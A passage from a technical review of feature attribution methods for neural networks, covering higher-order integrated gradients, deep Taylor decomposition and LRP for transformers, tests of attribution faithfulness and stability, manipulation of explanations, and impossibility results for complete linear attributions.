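A₁f = 3·x1 + x1² + x1·x2 and A₂f = x1·x2.

At (2, 1) these equal 12 and 2. But A₁f is itself a function of x1 and x2, so one can ask how much each feature contributes to it. Applying the operators again gives the second-order attributions aᵢⱼ = AᵢAⱼf:

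| | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each row adds up to the feature's ordinary contribution, because Aᵢf is zero at the baseline and integrated gradients is complete. The whole table therefore adds up to 14.

For two different features, the formula is

aᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)·(xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ s·t·Hᵢⱼ(b + s·t·(x − b)) ds dt,

where Hᵢⱼ is the Hessian entry for the pair. In the running example this is 2 · 1 · 2 · ¼ = 1. The diagonal formula adds a similar average of the first derivative. The integrand depends only on the product u = s·t, so software can replace the double integral with a single one over u, weighted by −ln u. With 100 points, that takes 100 Hessians instead of 10,000.

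The diagonal entries are easy to misread because they include part of the interaction. The table gives x2 a score of 1 with itself, although x2 has no effect on its own. Integrated gradients splits the 4-point interaction equally between the two features each time it is applied. After two applications, the off-diagonal entries contain only half of the interaction, and each diagonal entry contains a quarter, so an analyst who reads the off-diagonal entries as the whole interaction would underestimate it. A third application leaves 10.5 for x1 alone, 0.5 for x2 alone and 3 for combinations of the two. With more applications, these numbers approach the independent terms of 10 and 0 and the full interaction of 4.

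Butler and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated cases with eight features, where the true function contained one product of two features and two products of three features. They fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, and calculated the second-order attributions in two ways, from the Hessian formulas and by applying the method repeatedly. The results agreed approximately, and the second- and third-order attributions recovered the interactions in the true function.

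They also explained three valuations from a model of house prices in Taipei. The first-order contributions differed from house to house, but distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act jointly. Three houses are too few to show that this holds across the city.

Both tests used smooth models, but the two calculations can disagree on ReLU networks. In the small ReLU network, every Hessian entry along the path is zero except at the crease, so the Hessian formula gives no interaction between x1 and x2. Its entries sum to 1.80, although the score changes by 4 along the path. Composing the operators gives about 0.49 for each off-diagonal entry and a total of 4, because the point where the path crosses the crease moves with the input. Automatic differentiation does not account for this movement. An analyst would have to smooth the network first, or estimate the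 second derivative by repeating integrated gradients at slightly different inputs.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) applies Taylor expansion to one neuron at a time rather than to the whole network. The method starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing each neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it. It expands each neuron around a root point, where the neuron's output is zero, so the first-order terms account for all of the neuron's relevance.

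A neuron that computes ReLU(2·x1 − x2 − 1) outputs 2 for the inputs (2, 1). Suppose its relevance is also 2. The roots next to its active region lie on the line 2·x1 − x2 = 1, and the slopes there are 2 and −1. The root nearest the input is (1.2, 1.4), so x1 receives 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and x2 receives −1 × (−0.4) = 0.4.

Other roots give other answers:

| How the method chooses the root | Root | x1 | x2 |
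|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point (w²-rule) | (1.2, 1.4) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Reduce only inputs with positive weights (z⁺-rule) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Move towards the least favourable values between 0 and 3 (zᴮ-rule) | (1.33, 1.67) | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Reduce all inputs, but those with positive weights twice as fast (γ-rule, γ = 1) | (0.86, 0.71) | 2.29 | −0.29 |

All four divisions add up to 2. The w²-rule and the zᴮ-rule give x2 a positive contribution, although raising x2 lowers the neuron's output. The contribution is positive because each rule compares the input with a root where x2 is higher, but this could easily mislead someone who expects a comparison with zero.

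Montavon and colleagues wanted heatmaps to be conservative, meaning the contributions add up to the score, and positive, meaning none is negative. They acknowledge that these requirements are weak. Spreading the score evenly over all pixels would meet both, as would assigning all of it to the first pixel. Positivity also assumes that the input contains no evidence against the prediction. That may suit a network that detects whether an object is present, but a loan applicant usually has some features that favor approval and others that count against it.

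In the first experiment, a network with one hidden layer detected a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. A Taylor expansion of the whole network at the nearest root lost a large fraction of the score. The w²-rule and the zᴮ-rule preserved the whole score. The zᴮ-rule's heatmaps were blurred but lined up best with the digits.

In deeper networks, a hidden neuron's relevance depends on everything above it, so its exact root is hard to find. The usual shortcut is to assume that the relevance equals the neuron's output times a positive constant. If the example neuron's relevance is 6 instead of 2, the constant is 3, and the w²-rule divides the 6 points in the same proportions, into 4.8 and 1.2. The constant cancels out of the rule, so software doesn't have to calculate a root.

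This makes the method fast. Samek and colleagues compared speeds on the image network VGG-16. LRP, which uses rules of this kind, produced 204 explanations per second, while integrated gradients with 25 evaluations produced 5.8. They also show that the γ-rule resembles the chain rule with some smoothing built into each layer, so it obtains part of SmoothGrad's effect from a single backward pass. However, the software requires access to the network's individual layers, and someone has to choose a rule for each one.

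### The dispute over root points

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the theory behind the method does not justify the explanations the method produces. They consider two cases, depending on whether the root points move when the input changes.

If the roots stay fixed while the input moves within a linear region, the method provably reduces to the network's gradient times the difference between the input and a root, plus a constant term. With a root at zero and no constant, this is gradient × input. The layer-by-layer calculation then adds nothing, although its purpose was to find something more stable than the gradient.

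If the roots do move, their movement affects the result. In the example neuron, the nearest root gives x1 80% of the output, so x1's contribution is 1.6 and rises by 1.6 per unit of x1. With a root fixed at (1.2, 1.4), the contribution is also 1.6 but rises by 2 per unit. The next expansion down differentiates this contribution, so the two roots pass different amounts to the layer below. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of moving roots could justify any explanation.

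The choice of root leaves a lot of freedom, even for one neuron. A root at (10, 19) gives the example neuron's inputs contributions of −16 and 18, which still add up to 2. That root is an unreasonable choice, but Taylor's theorem doesn't exclude it. Excluding it takes a further requirement, for example that the root be nearby or realistic. This part of the critique seems right. A rule needs evidence of its own, though some rules may still work well.

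Sixt and Landgraf also object that the practical shortcut ignores the theory's requirement that a root lie in the same linear region as the input. Outside that region, the slopes may be completely different. They calculated the roots explicitly for 1,000 inputs to a small random three-layer network. Every rule they tested produced some roots outside the input's region. Some roots also had exactly the same network output as the input, so these roots could not explain that output. Smooth activation functions would remove the linear regions, but each layer would then add another order of derivatives, and it is unclear how these behave in a deep network.

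The z⁺-rule has a more practical problem. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, in *When Explanations Lie*, had already found that many propagation methods, including deep Taylor decomposition and LRP, gave explanations that did not depend on the weights of later layers. This happens because the methods repeatedly mix positive shares of relevance. Suppose each layer has two neurons, which pass their relevance down in proportions of 70:30 and 40:60. After one layer, the distributions of relevance from the two starting neurons differ by 30 percentage points. After five layers, they differ by only about 0.2. The heatmap is then nearly the same whichever class it explains.

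Sixt and Landgraf confirmed this on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. The z⁺-rule highlighted the right object, but the heatmap did not visibly change when they used the rule to explain a wrong answer. It did change when they altered the question, because this network mixes the question with the image features early. A heatmap can therefore look accurate and still reveal little about why the network preferred one answer to another.

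Using the z⁺-rule only in convolutional layers and a gradient-like rule in the final layers makes the heatmaps depend on the class. Sixt and Landgraf agree that this is an improvement, but note that the later layers can then only brighten or dim coarse blocks of a nearly fixed map.

Several of LRP's developers defended the method in Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They respond to the earlier criticism that replacing the upper layers' weights with random numbers barely changes the explanations, but do not discuss the argument about root points. They argue that a large change under this test is not evidence of quality, because a noisy explanation changes a lot even if it carries no information. They add that a faithful explanation should keep some of its structure, because the lower layers still respond strongly to some parts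 of the image and not to others.

They support the second point with a theorem about a neuron with random weights. If one of two equally large groups of inputs is at least ten times as active as the other, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive output. They also found that a residual network's class scores before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated, because connections that skip the layer carried much of the signal.

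These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. They are weaker objections to the experiment with wrong answers, which used a trained network with no random weights. Two classes may well depend on many of the same pixels, but the evidence for "cube" should not look identical to the evidence for "sphere".

### Layer-wise rules for transformers

Transformers add two operations that these rules were not designed for. Attention multiplies values from each token (a word or part of a word) by weights that also depend on the input. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a list of numbers, then divides the result by the list's standard deviation. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies these operations as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable.

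The simplified normalisation f(x1, x2) = x1/√(x1² + x2²) shows the problem. With inputs of 3 and 4, the output is 0.6, but gradient × input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. The sum is zero for any differentiable function whose output stays the same when all its inputs are multiplied by the same positive number. Treating the divisor as a constant 5 gives contributions of 0.6 and 0 instead. These add up to the output, but they don't reflect that raising x2 would lower it.

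Researchers handle attention in two main ways. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 8, giving 4. Gradient × input assigns 4 to each factor and so counts the product twice. CP-LRP, the method in *XAI for Transformers*, treats the weight as a constant and assigns all 4 to the value, so it can miss a word whose only role is to direct attention to another word. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, assign 2 to each factor and pass the weight's share back to the parts of the network that set it.

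AttnLRP takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on vision transformers and on language models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b, and report that it was more faithful than the alternatives.

However, the result of splitting products in half depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this flaw with x1·x2·x3, where the values are 2, 3 and 4. The table adds gradient × input and integrated gradients to this example.

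| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computing (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, computing x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient × input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Leave-one-out, like occlusion, removes one feature at a time. It depends only on the model's outputs, so the order of multiplication cannot affect it. You et al. confirmed that the order does affect AttnLRP in a simplified attention network for handwritten digits. When they computed the same function in two orders, the two sets of AttnLRP attributions had a correlation of only 0.79.

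They then compared several methods on BERT, an older language model, using short sentences from film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). The last column measures how well each method separates important words from unimportant ones when the test removes words in order. Higher values are better in both columns.

| Data | Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 |
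| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| IMDB | Integrated gradients | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |

You and colleagues attribute CP-LRP's advantage on SST to the fact that it skips the softmax, the step that turns raw attention scores into weights. AttnLRP uses a first-order expansion there, which can be inaccurate when the weights are nearly equal. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers, so a mixture of the two methods might do better than either. But CP-LRP's advantage almost disappears on IMDB, and leave-one-out is a questionable standard because it has the same problems with interactions as occlusion. Even so, the poor results for integrated gradients show that a method can be complete and unaffected by the order of calculation and still agree with neither test.

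Other recent work fills gaps in the rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations applied LRP inside the attention blocks but skipped the fully connected blocks between them. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the rules also need to assign relevance to the tokens' positions.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces the work of writing rules for each new architecture by attaching them to the elementary operations that automatic-differentiation software records. It postpones any step that needs values not yet available. The paper calls the method model-agnostic in the sense that it works with many architectures, but it still needs access to the network's internal calculations.

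Many of these rules amount to multiplying the input by a modified gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP this way for forecasting models and uses the average absolute contribution as a stand-in for the average squared slope. These two measures can rank features differently, as they did for the investments in the section on first-order contributions.

James Golden makes local linear maps of language models by holding parts of the calculation constant throughout the network. If the attention weights, the divisors and the gates in the activation functions all keep their current values, a network without biases becomes a single matrix. Multiplying this matrix by the input gives terms that add up exactly to the output. But the matrix is valid only for that input, and its entries are not slopes. In the normalisation example, the frozen map has entries of 0.2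 and 0, while the true slopes are 0.128 and −0.096. Such a map can show how the network computed this output, but it can't reliably predict what would happen if a word changed.

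## Testing whether the contributions describe the model

A Taylor polynomial can fit a model perfectly and a reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a lender's score includes the term f(x) = 4x − x², where x is the number of credit cards an applicant holds, and the baseline is an applicant with no cards. A second-order expansion reproduces this function exactly, and with only one feature there are no interactions to divide among features.

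| Cards | Contribution, f(x) − f(0) | Slope | Effect of one more card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | −5 |

The applicants with one and three cards get the same contribution. Both might conclude that more cards would help, but another card would raise the first applicant's score and lower the second's. The applicant with four cards gets a contribution of zero, but a fifth card would lower the score by 5 points. The contributions correctly compare each applicant with someone who has no cards, but they don't show how the score changes when the number of cards changes. Checking the polynomial's fit would not reveal this misunderstanding.

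Testing an attribution therefore means testing a particular use of it. Researchers mostly test whether the top-ranked features matter to the model, whether the attribution depends on what the model learned, whether it matches a known answer, and whether it stays about the same when the input changes slightly.

### Deleting and inserting features

The deletion and insertion tests described earlier are popular because they need no correct answer to compare against, but they use only the ranking of the features. In the running example, gradient × input gives 18 and 4, Shapley values give 12 and 2, and the expansion at the baseline gives 6 and 0. All three rank x1 first, so they get identical deletion and insertion scores, although their totals range from 6 to 22.

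The scores also depend on what replaces a deleted feature. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that replacement values that remove information effectively also make images less like the network's training data. A score may therefore fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because evidence was lost. Insertion starts from an unfamiliar image, so methods score higher if they make the image recognisable in fewer steps. This is why insertion scores vary less with the replacement value, and the smaller variation doesn't make them more trustworthy.

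*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises attributions directly for these curves. It evaluates them with two kinds of perturbation because the scores are very sensitive to which kind is used. A method that optimises for a test should do well on it, as TaylorPODA did on its own ranking measure, so it needs evidence beyond that test.

Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. In the ROAR test (remove and retrain), the analyst replaces the top-ranked features with an uninformative value in all the data, trains a new model and measures how far its accuracy falls. Katakam ran this test on census income data for 45,222 people and on data for 30,000 credit card customers, removing between 5% and 50% of the features. The five methods gave similar results. Their average accuracy over the removals ranged from 78.8% to 80.1% on the income data, compared with 81.5% with every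 feature. On the credit data it ranged from 74.9% to 76.7%, compared with 77.4%.

Katakam concludes that all five methods identify comparably important features. But the remaining features may carry much the same information, in which case removing the top features in any ranking would have little effect on performance. A random ranking would help distinguish these explanations, but the published table doesn't include one.

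Retraining also changes the model under test. If a lender's model uses only income, and tax paid carries the same information, a model retrained without income will use tax paid instead. Its accuracy will barely fall, even though the original model relied entirely on income. Because ROAR averages attributions over the whole dataset, it also cannot test the explanation given to one applicant.

### Randomising the weights

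A heatmap can look convincing merely because it traces the outlines in a photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model at all, produced pictures much like some attribution maps. They proposed two tests:

- Weight randomisation replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after.
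- Label randomisation trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

If randomising a network's layers hardly changes the map, the map can't be explaining what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on a large ImageNet classifier and on smaller networks that classify digits and clothing. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised.

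In gradient × input and integrated gradients maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the model's layers. But the rank correlation between the signed attribution values before and after randomisation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline survived because both methods multiply by the input, whatever the model's weights are. An analyst should therefore compare the signed values rather than judge the maps by eye.

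A method can pass this test without describing the model. A program that used the model's weights to seed random noise would pass easily, and Binder and colleagues' objection that a large change is not evidence of quality applies here too. Failing isn't always conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

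### Planted answers

To check whether an attribution is right, researchers build models whose workings they already know. In *XAI-Units* (2025), Lee, Wong and colleagues set the weights of small networks by hand so that each has one kind of behaviour. The table shows the mean squared difference between each method's attributions and the expected ones, over 1,000 test cases and five repetitions. Lower values are better.

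| Behaviour | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| A category changes another feature's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| A value of zero matters | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
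| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.352 | 0.064 |

Gradient × input fails badly when zero is a meaningful value, such as a heart rate of zero, because it multiplies the slope by zero and so gives the feature a contribution of zero. When one feature cancels another, the hidden units have zero gradients, so both gradient methods attribute nothing to either feature. Shapley sampling, which tries the features in different combinations, does best. KernelSHAP estimates the same quantity, so its much larger errors probably come mostly from the estimation.

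The third row partly reflects a disagreement about definitions. Suppose a feature with the value 2 has a weight of 1 in category 0 and 3 in category 1, the applicant is in category 1, and the baseline is zero for both the feature and the category. Gradient × input gives the feature 3 × 2 = 6, and its perfect score implies that this is the correct answer under the benchmark. Exact Shapley values would give 4 to the feature and 2 to the category. The benchmark counts that as an error, although it is only a different way of dividing the interaction between the two.

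Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. Integrated gradients and Shapley sampling had similar errors on most tasks, with 0.060 and 0.068 respectively for cancelling features and 0.034 each for logical OR. Gradient × input was less accurate than both on every task in the table. For tabular data, an analyst with access to gradients therefore seems to lose little by choosing integrated gradients over sampling, but loses accuracy by using a single gradient.

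The results for text were very different. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared, then measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. For the version that followed the trigger most reliably, removing one token at a time scored a perfect 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04. Integrated gradients probably scored so low because its straight path runs through points between tokens that don't correspond to any text.

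Katakam's synthetic tasks use networks trained on 20 features, of which 14 or 15 are pure noise. The table shows the rank correlation with the planted attributions on two tasks and the share of attribution given to noise features on the second task.

| Method | Correlation, linear task | Correlation, interaction task | Share given to noise, interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's method) | 0.707 | 0.534 | 40% |
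| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.466 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.432 | 53% |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.431 | 54% |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.230 | 63% |

The version of SHAP used here is designed for neural networks and uses the network's internals, so LIME is the only sampling method. LIME does well when the true rule is linear and poorly when features interact. Gradient × input took about 0.01 seconds per dataset, compared with 2 seconds for integrated gradients, 15 for LIME and 33 for SHAP.

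These planted answers come from the rule that generated the data, not from the trained network. The networks fitted their training data perfectly, including labels that random noise had changed, so they may well have used the noise features to memorise those labels. An attribution that gives half its weight to noise features could then accurately describe an overfitted model. AGOP-IxG filters each gradient through patterns common to the training set, which may bring its attributions closer to the true rule and further from the model. Setting the weights by hand, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids this ambiguity.

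For photographs, the ranking of methods depends on the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares methods on whether the top pixel falls inside the object (the pointing game), on a deletion test, and on how much the attribution changes when the input does:

| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
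| Gradient | 0.556 | 5.91 | 1.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.635 | 5.83 | 0.947 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 5.17 | 0.600 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 5.99 | 0.672 |

LIME is the best of these four methods at finding the object and the worst on the deletion test. The pointing game assumes that the network relies on the object for its prediction. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate attribution would highlight the water and be scored as a miss.

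### Changing the explanation without changing the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested the stability of attributions on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They shifted every pixel up or down at random by 8 grey levels. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether they used plain gradients, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients.

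They then searched for the most damaging changes of the same size, taking up to 300 small steps that each increased the difference between the old and new attributions. The predicted label stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. In a photograph of a truck, the changes shifted the importance to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but it was still vulnerable.

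Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new explanation in advance. Their search minimises

‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ·‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where x′ is the altered image, h(x′) its attribution map, h* the target map and g the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. In one case they gave a photograph of a dog the attribution map of a cat. They tested six attribution methods on 100 images each. No classification changed, and the median change in output was about 0.001.

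The Hessian shows why this is possible. A small change δ in the input changes the score by about ∇f(x)·δ, but it changes the gradient by about H(x)·δ. If the model curves sharply, some input changes can barely affect the score but completely alter the gradient. One example is f(x1, x2) = 5·x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2). At x2 = 0, the slopes with respect to x1 and x2 are 5 and 10. Raising x2 by 0.00314 (π/1000) changes the second slope to −10 and leaves the score unchanged. The sine term never moves the score by more than 0.01, but its second derivative reaches 10,000.

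The attack is easier when the model has many features. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a single unit, g(w·x). Shifting every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the gradient in proportion to ε·Σ|wᵢ|. If the d weights are equal in size and the weight vector has length 1, that sum is √d, which is about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image and 4.5 for a credit model with 20 features. They also found that small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs. Tabular models are probably less exposed, although a steep threshold near an applicant's feature values could cause the same problem.

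Dombrowski and colleagues propose smoothing the network when computing the explanation, by replacing each ReLU with a softplus of sharpness β. They prove that, where the gradient does not become too small, its direction changes by at most β·C times the distance moved along the surface of constant score, with C a constant that depends on the weights. Lowering β therefore limits the possible manipulation. Softplus becomes ReLU as β goes to infinity, so there is no such bound for the original ReLU network. A β of around 1 worked well and largely recovered the original maps from manipulated images.

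For a network with one layer, this smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise, but it needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation, though with less success. In the sine example, SmoothGrad with noise of only 0.01 reduces x2's slope from 10 to practically zero. This value better indicates whether x2 matters over realistic changes, but it is the wrong slope at the input.

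An unstable attribution can still be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient is correct at both the original and the altered image, and that the fragility comes from the network. Stability scores alone therefore can't distinguish a faulty method from one that accurately describes an erratic model.

A model's owner can also manipulate explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite an attack on LIME and SHAP in which researchers trained models that discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the unrealistic inputs that these methods query. This seems the more serious threat in credit scoring, because a lender has more opportunity and motive to manipulate explanations than an applicant has to tamper with an input.

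### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

The credit card example is a case of a general result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how the model behaves when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. The user has to choose between two possibilities, for example that the score rises or that it falls, and sees only the attribution. The theorem has three main assumptions:

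- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients qualify.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include both behaviours near the input, joined to simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition.

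Under these assumptions, any rule for reading the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

The proof relies on the distance between the input and the baseline. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's scores at these two points, but the user is asking only about the model's behaviour near the input. For any behaviour near the input, the model can therefore be chosen elsewhere to produce any contribution. With an input of 3 and a baseline of 0, both f(x) = x and f(x) = 4x − x² give a contribution of 3, but the first is increasing at the input and the second is decreasing.

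So a positive contribution doesn't guarantee that raising the feature raises the score, and a contribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature. People do make these inferences. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which concluded that rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

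The plain gradient is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, but it provably detects whether the model is sensitive to a feature if the range is small enough. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar contrast for 116 features inside a language model. SHAP and integrated gradients correlated moderately (0.26 to 0.28) with the size of the effects of altering these features, but did not reliably track the direction of those effects. The weights of a linear probe, which are its slopes, tracked direction with a correlation of 0.41.

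Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at the average case, since a worst-case theorem might not matter much in practice. For simple models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs from the slope's sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

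The theorem applies when the user knows little about the model. If a lender builds a model whose score can only fall as debt rises, the user already knows the direction of debt's effect and needs the attribution only for the amount. The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

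A user with a definite question can put it to the model directly. To find out whether the model reacts to a feature within a range δ, Bilodeau and colleagues query it at n random values in that range and look for a change in the score. If the score never changes faster than L per unit, and the change of interest is at least ε, they give the chance of detecting it as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting a change for one feature. If the change appears only at the edge of the range, each query is half as likely to detect it, so about eleven queries would be safer. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the response may appear only for particular combinations of values. The applicant with three credit cards needs only two queries, which show that the score would be 4 with two cards and 0 with four.

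### When methods disagree

Attribution methods often give different results, as the low rank correlations reported earlier suggest. Some of these differences are harmless because the methods calculate different things. Gradient × input, Shapley values and the expansion at the baseline all describe the running example correctly by their own definitions. Results from a single method can also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison in which switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to a mean baseline could reverse the signs of most features' contributions.

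They recommend investigating a disagreement in this order:

1. Check that both methods explain the same score and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare the baselines and how each method treats missing features.
3. Rerun each method with more samples or steps to measure its approximation error.
4. Report a real disagreement only if these checks do not explain it.

Software errors can also distort attributions. Lee and colleagues found that DeepLIFT in the popular Captum library normalised its results when explaining probabilities but not when explaining logits, the reverse of what its inventors recommended. On a test of irrelevant features, the error was 62.9 with the default settings and zero after the correction.

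Correlated features cause disagreements that better software can't remove. Two equally accurate models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, such as income and tax paid. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" here presumably means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, since a ranking has no total.) *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features can fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, and shows that attributions to groups can succeed. This again favours reporting one contribution for income and tax together.

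Evaluation measures also disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, earlier work found that the method ranked highest by one faithfulness measure is often ranked lowest by another. An analyst who reports only the most favourable measure can make almost any method look good.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The right-hand column applies each item to a Taylor-based attribution.

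| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model and score | The model, its training data, and whether f is a logit, log-odds, probability or price |
| Features and display | Units, encodings and groups, and whether the display shows signed or absolute values |
| Baseline | The reference input or sample, and its score |
| Missing features | What replaces an absent feature, or how widely the queries spread around the input |
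| Path or sampling design | The expansion point and order, or the path and number of steps |
| Guarantees | Whether the method is complete, and how it divides interactions |
| Approximation | The total gap, the finite-difference step, the number of queries and any random seeds |
| Randomisation test | How far the signed attributions change when the weights or labels are random |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each, with the perturbations used |
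| Known weaknesses | Saturation, nearby thresholds, correlated features |

An outsider who can only query the model can't randomise its weights or retrain it, and should say so.

In one of Sarpong and Commey's worked examples, a short paragraph covers all ten checklist items for a credit-risk model with 14 features. It lists 1,000 reference cases, a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio, and an infidelity of 0.012. Infidelity is a squared error and the score is a probability of default, so the typical error is about 11 percentage points. If the noise in the test usually changes the probability by less than that, predicting no change would be more accurate than using the contributions. A report should therefore give the error in the units of the score, next to the typical change.

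The checklist doesn't cover the conclusion the reader will draw, and in the credit card example that conclusion was wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, so a report should state the intended use and include a direct query of the model that tests it. The applicant with three cards would then see that having three cards adds 3 points compared with having none, and that a fourth card would remove those 3 points.
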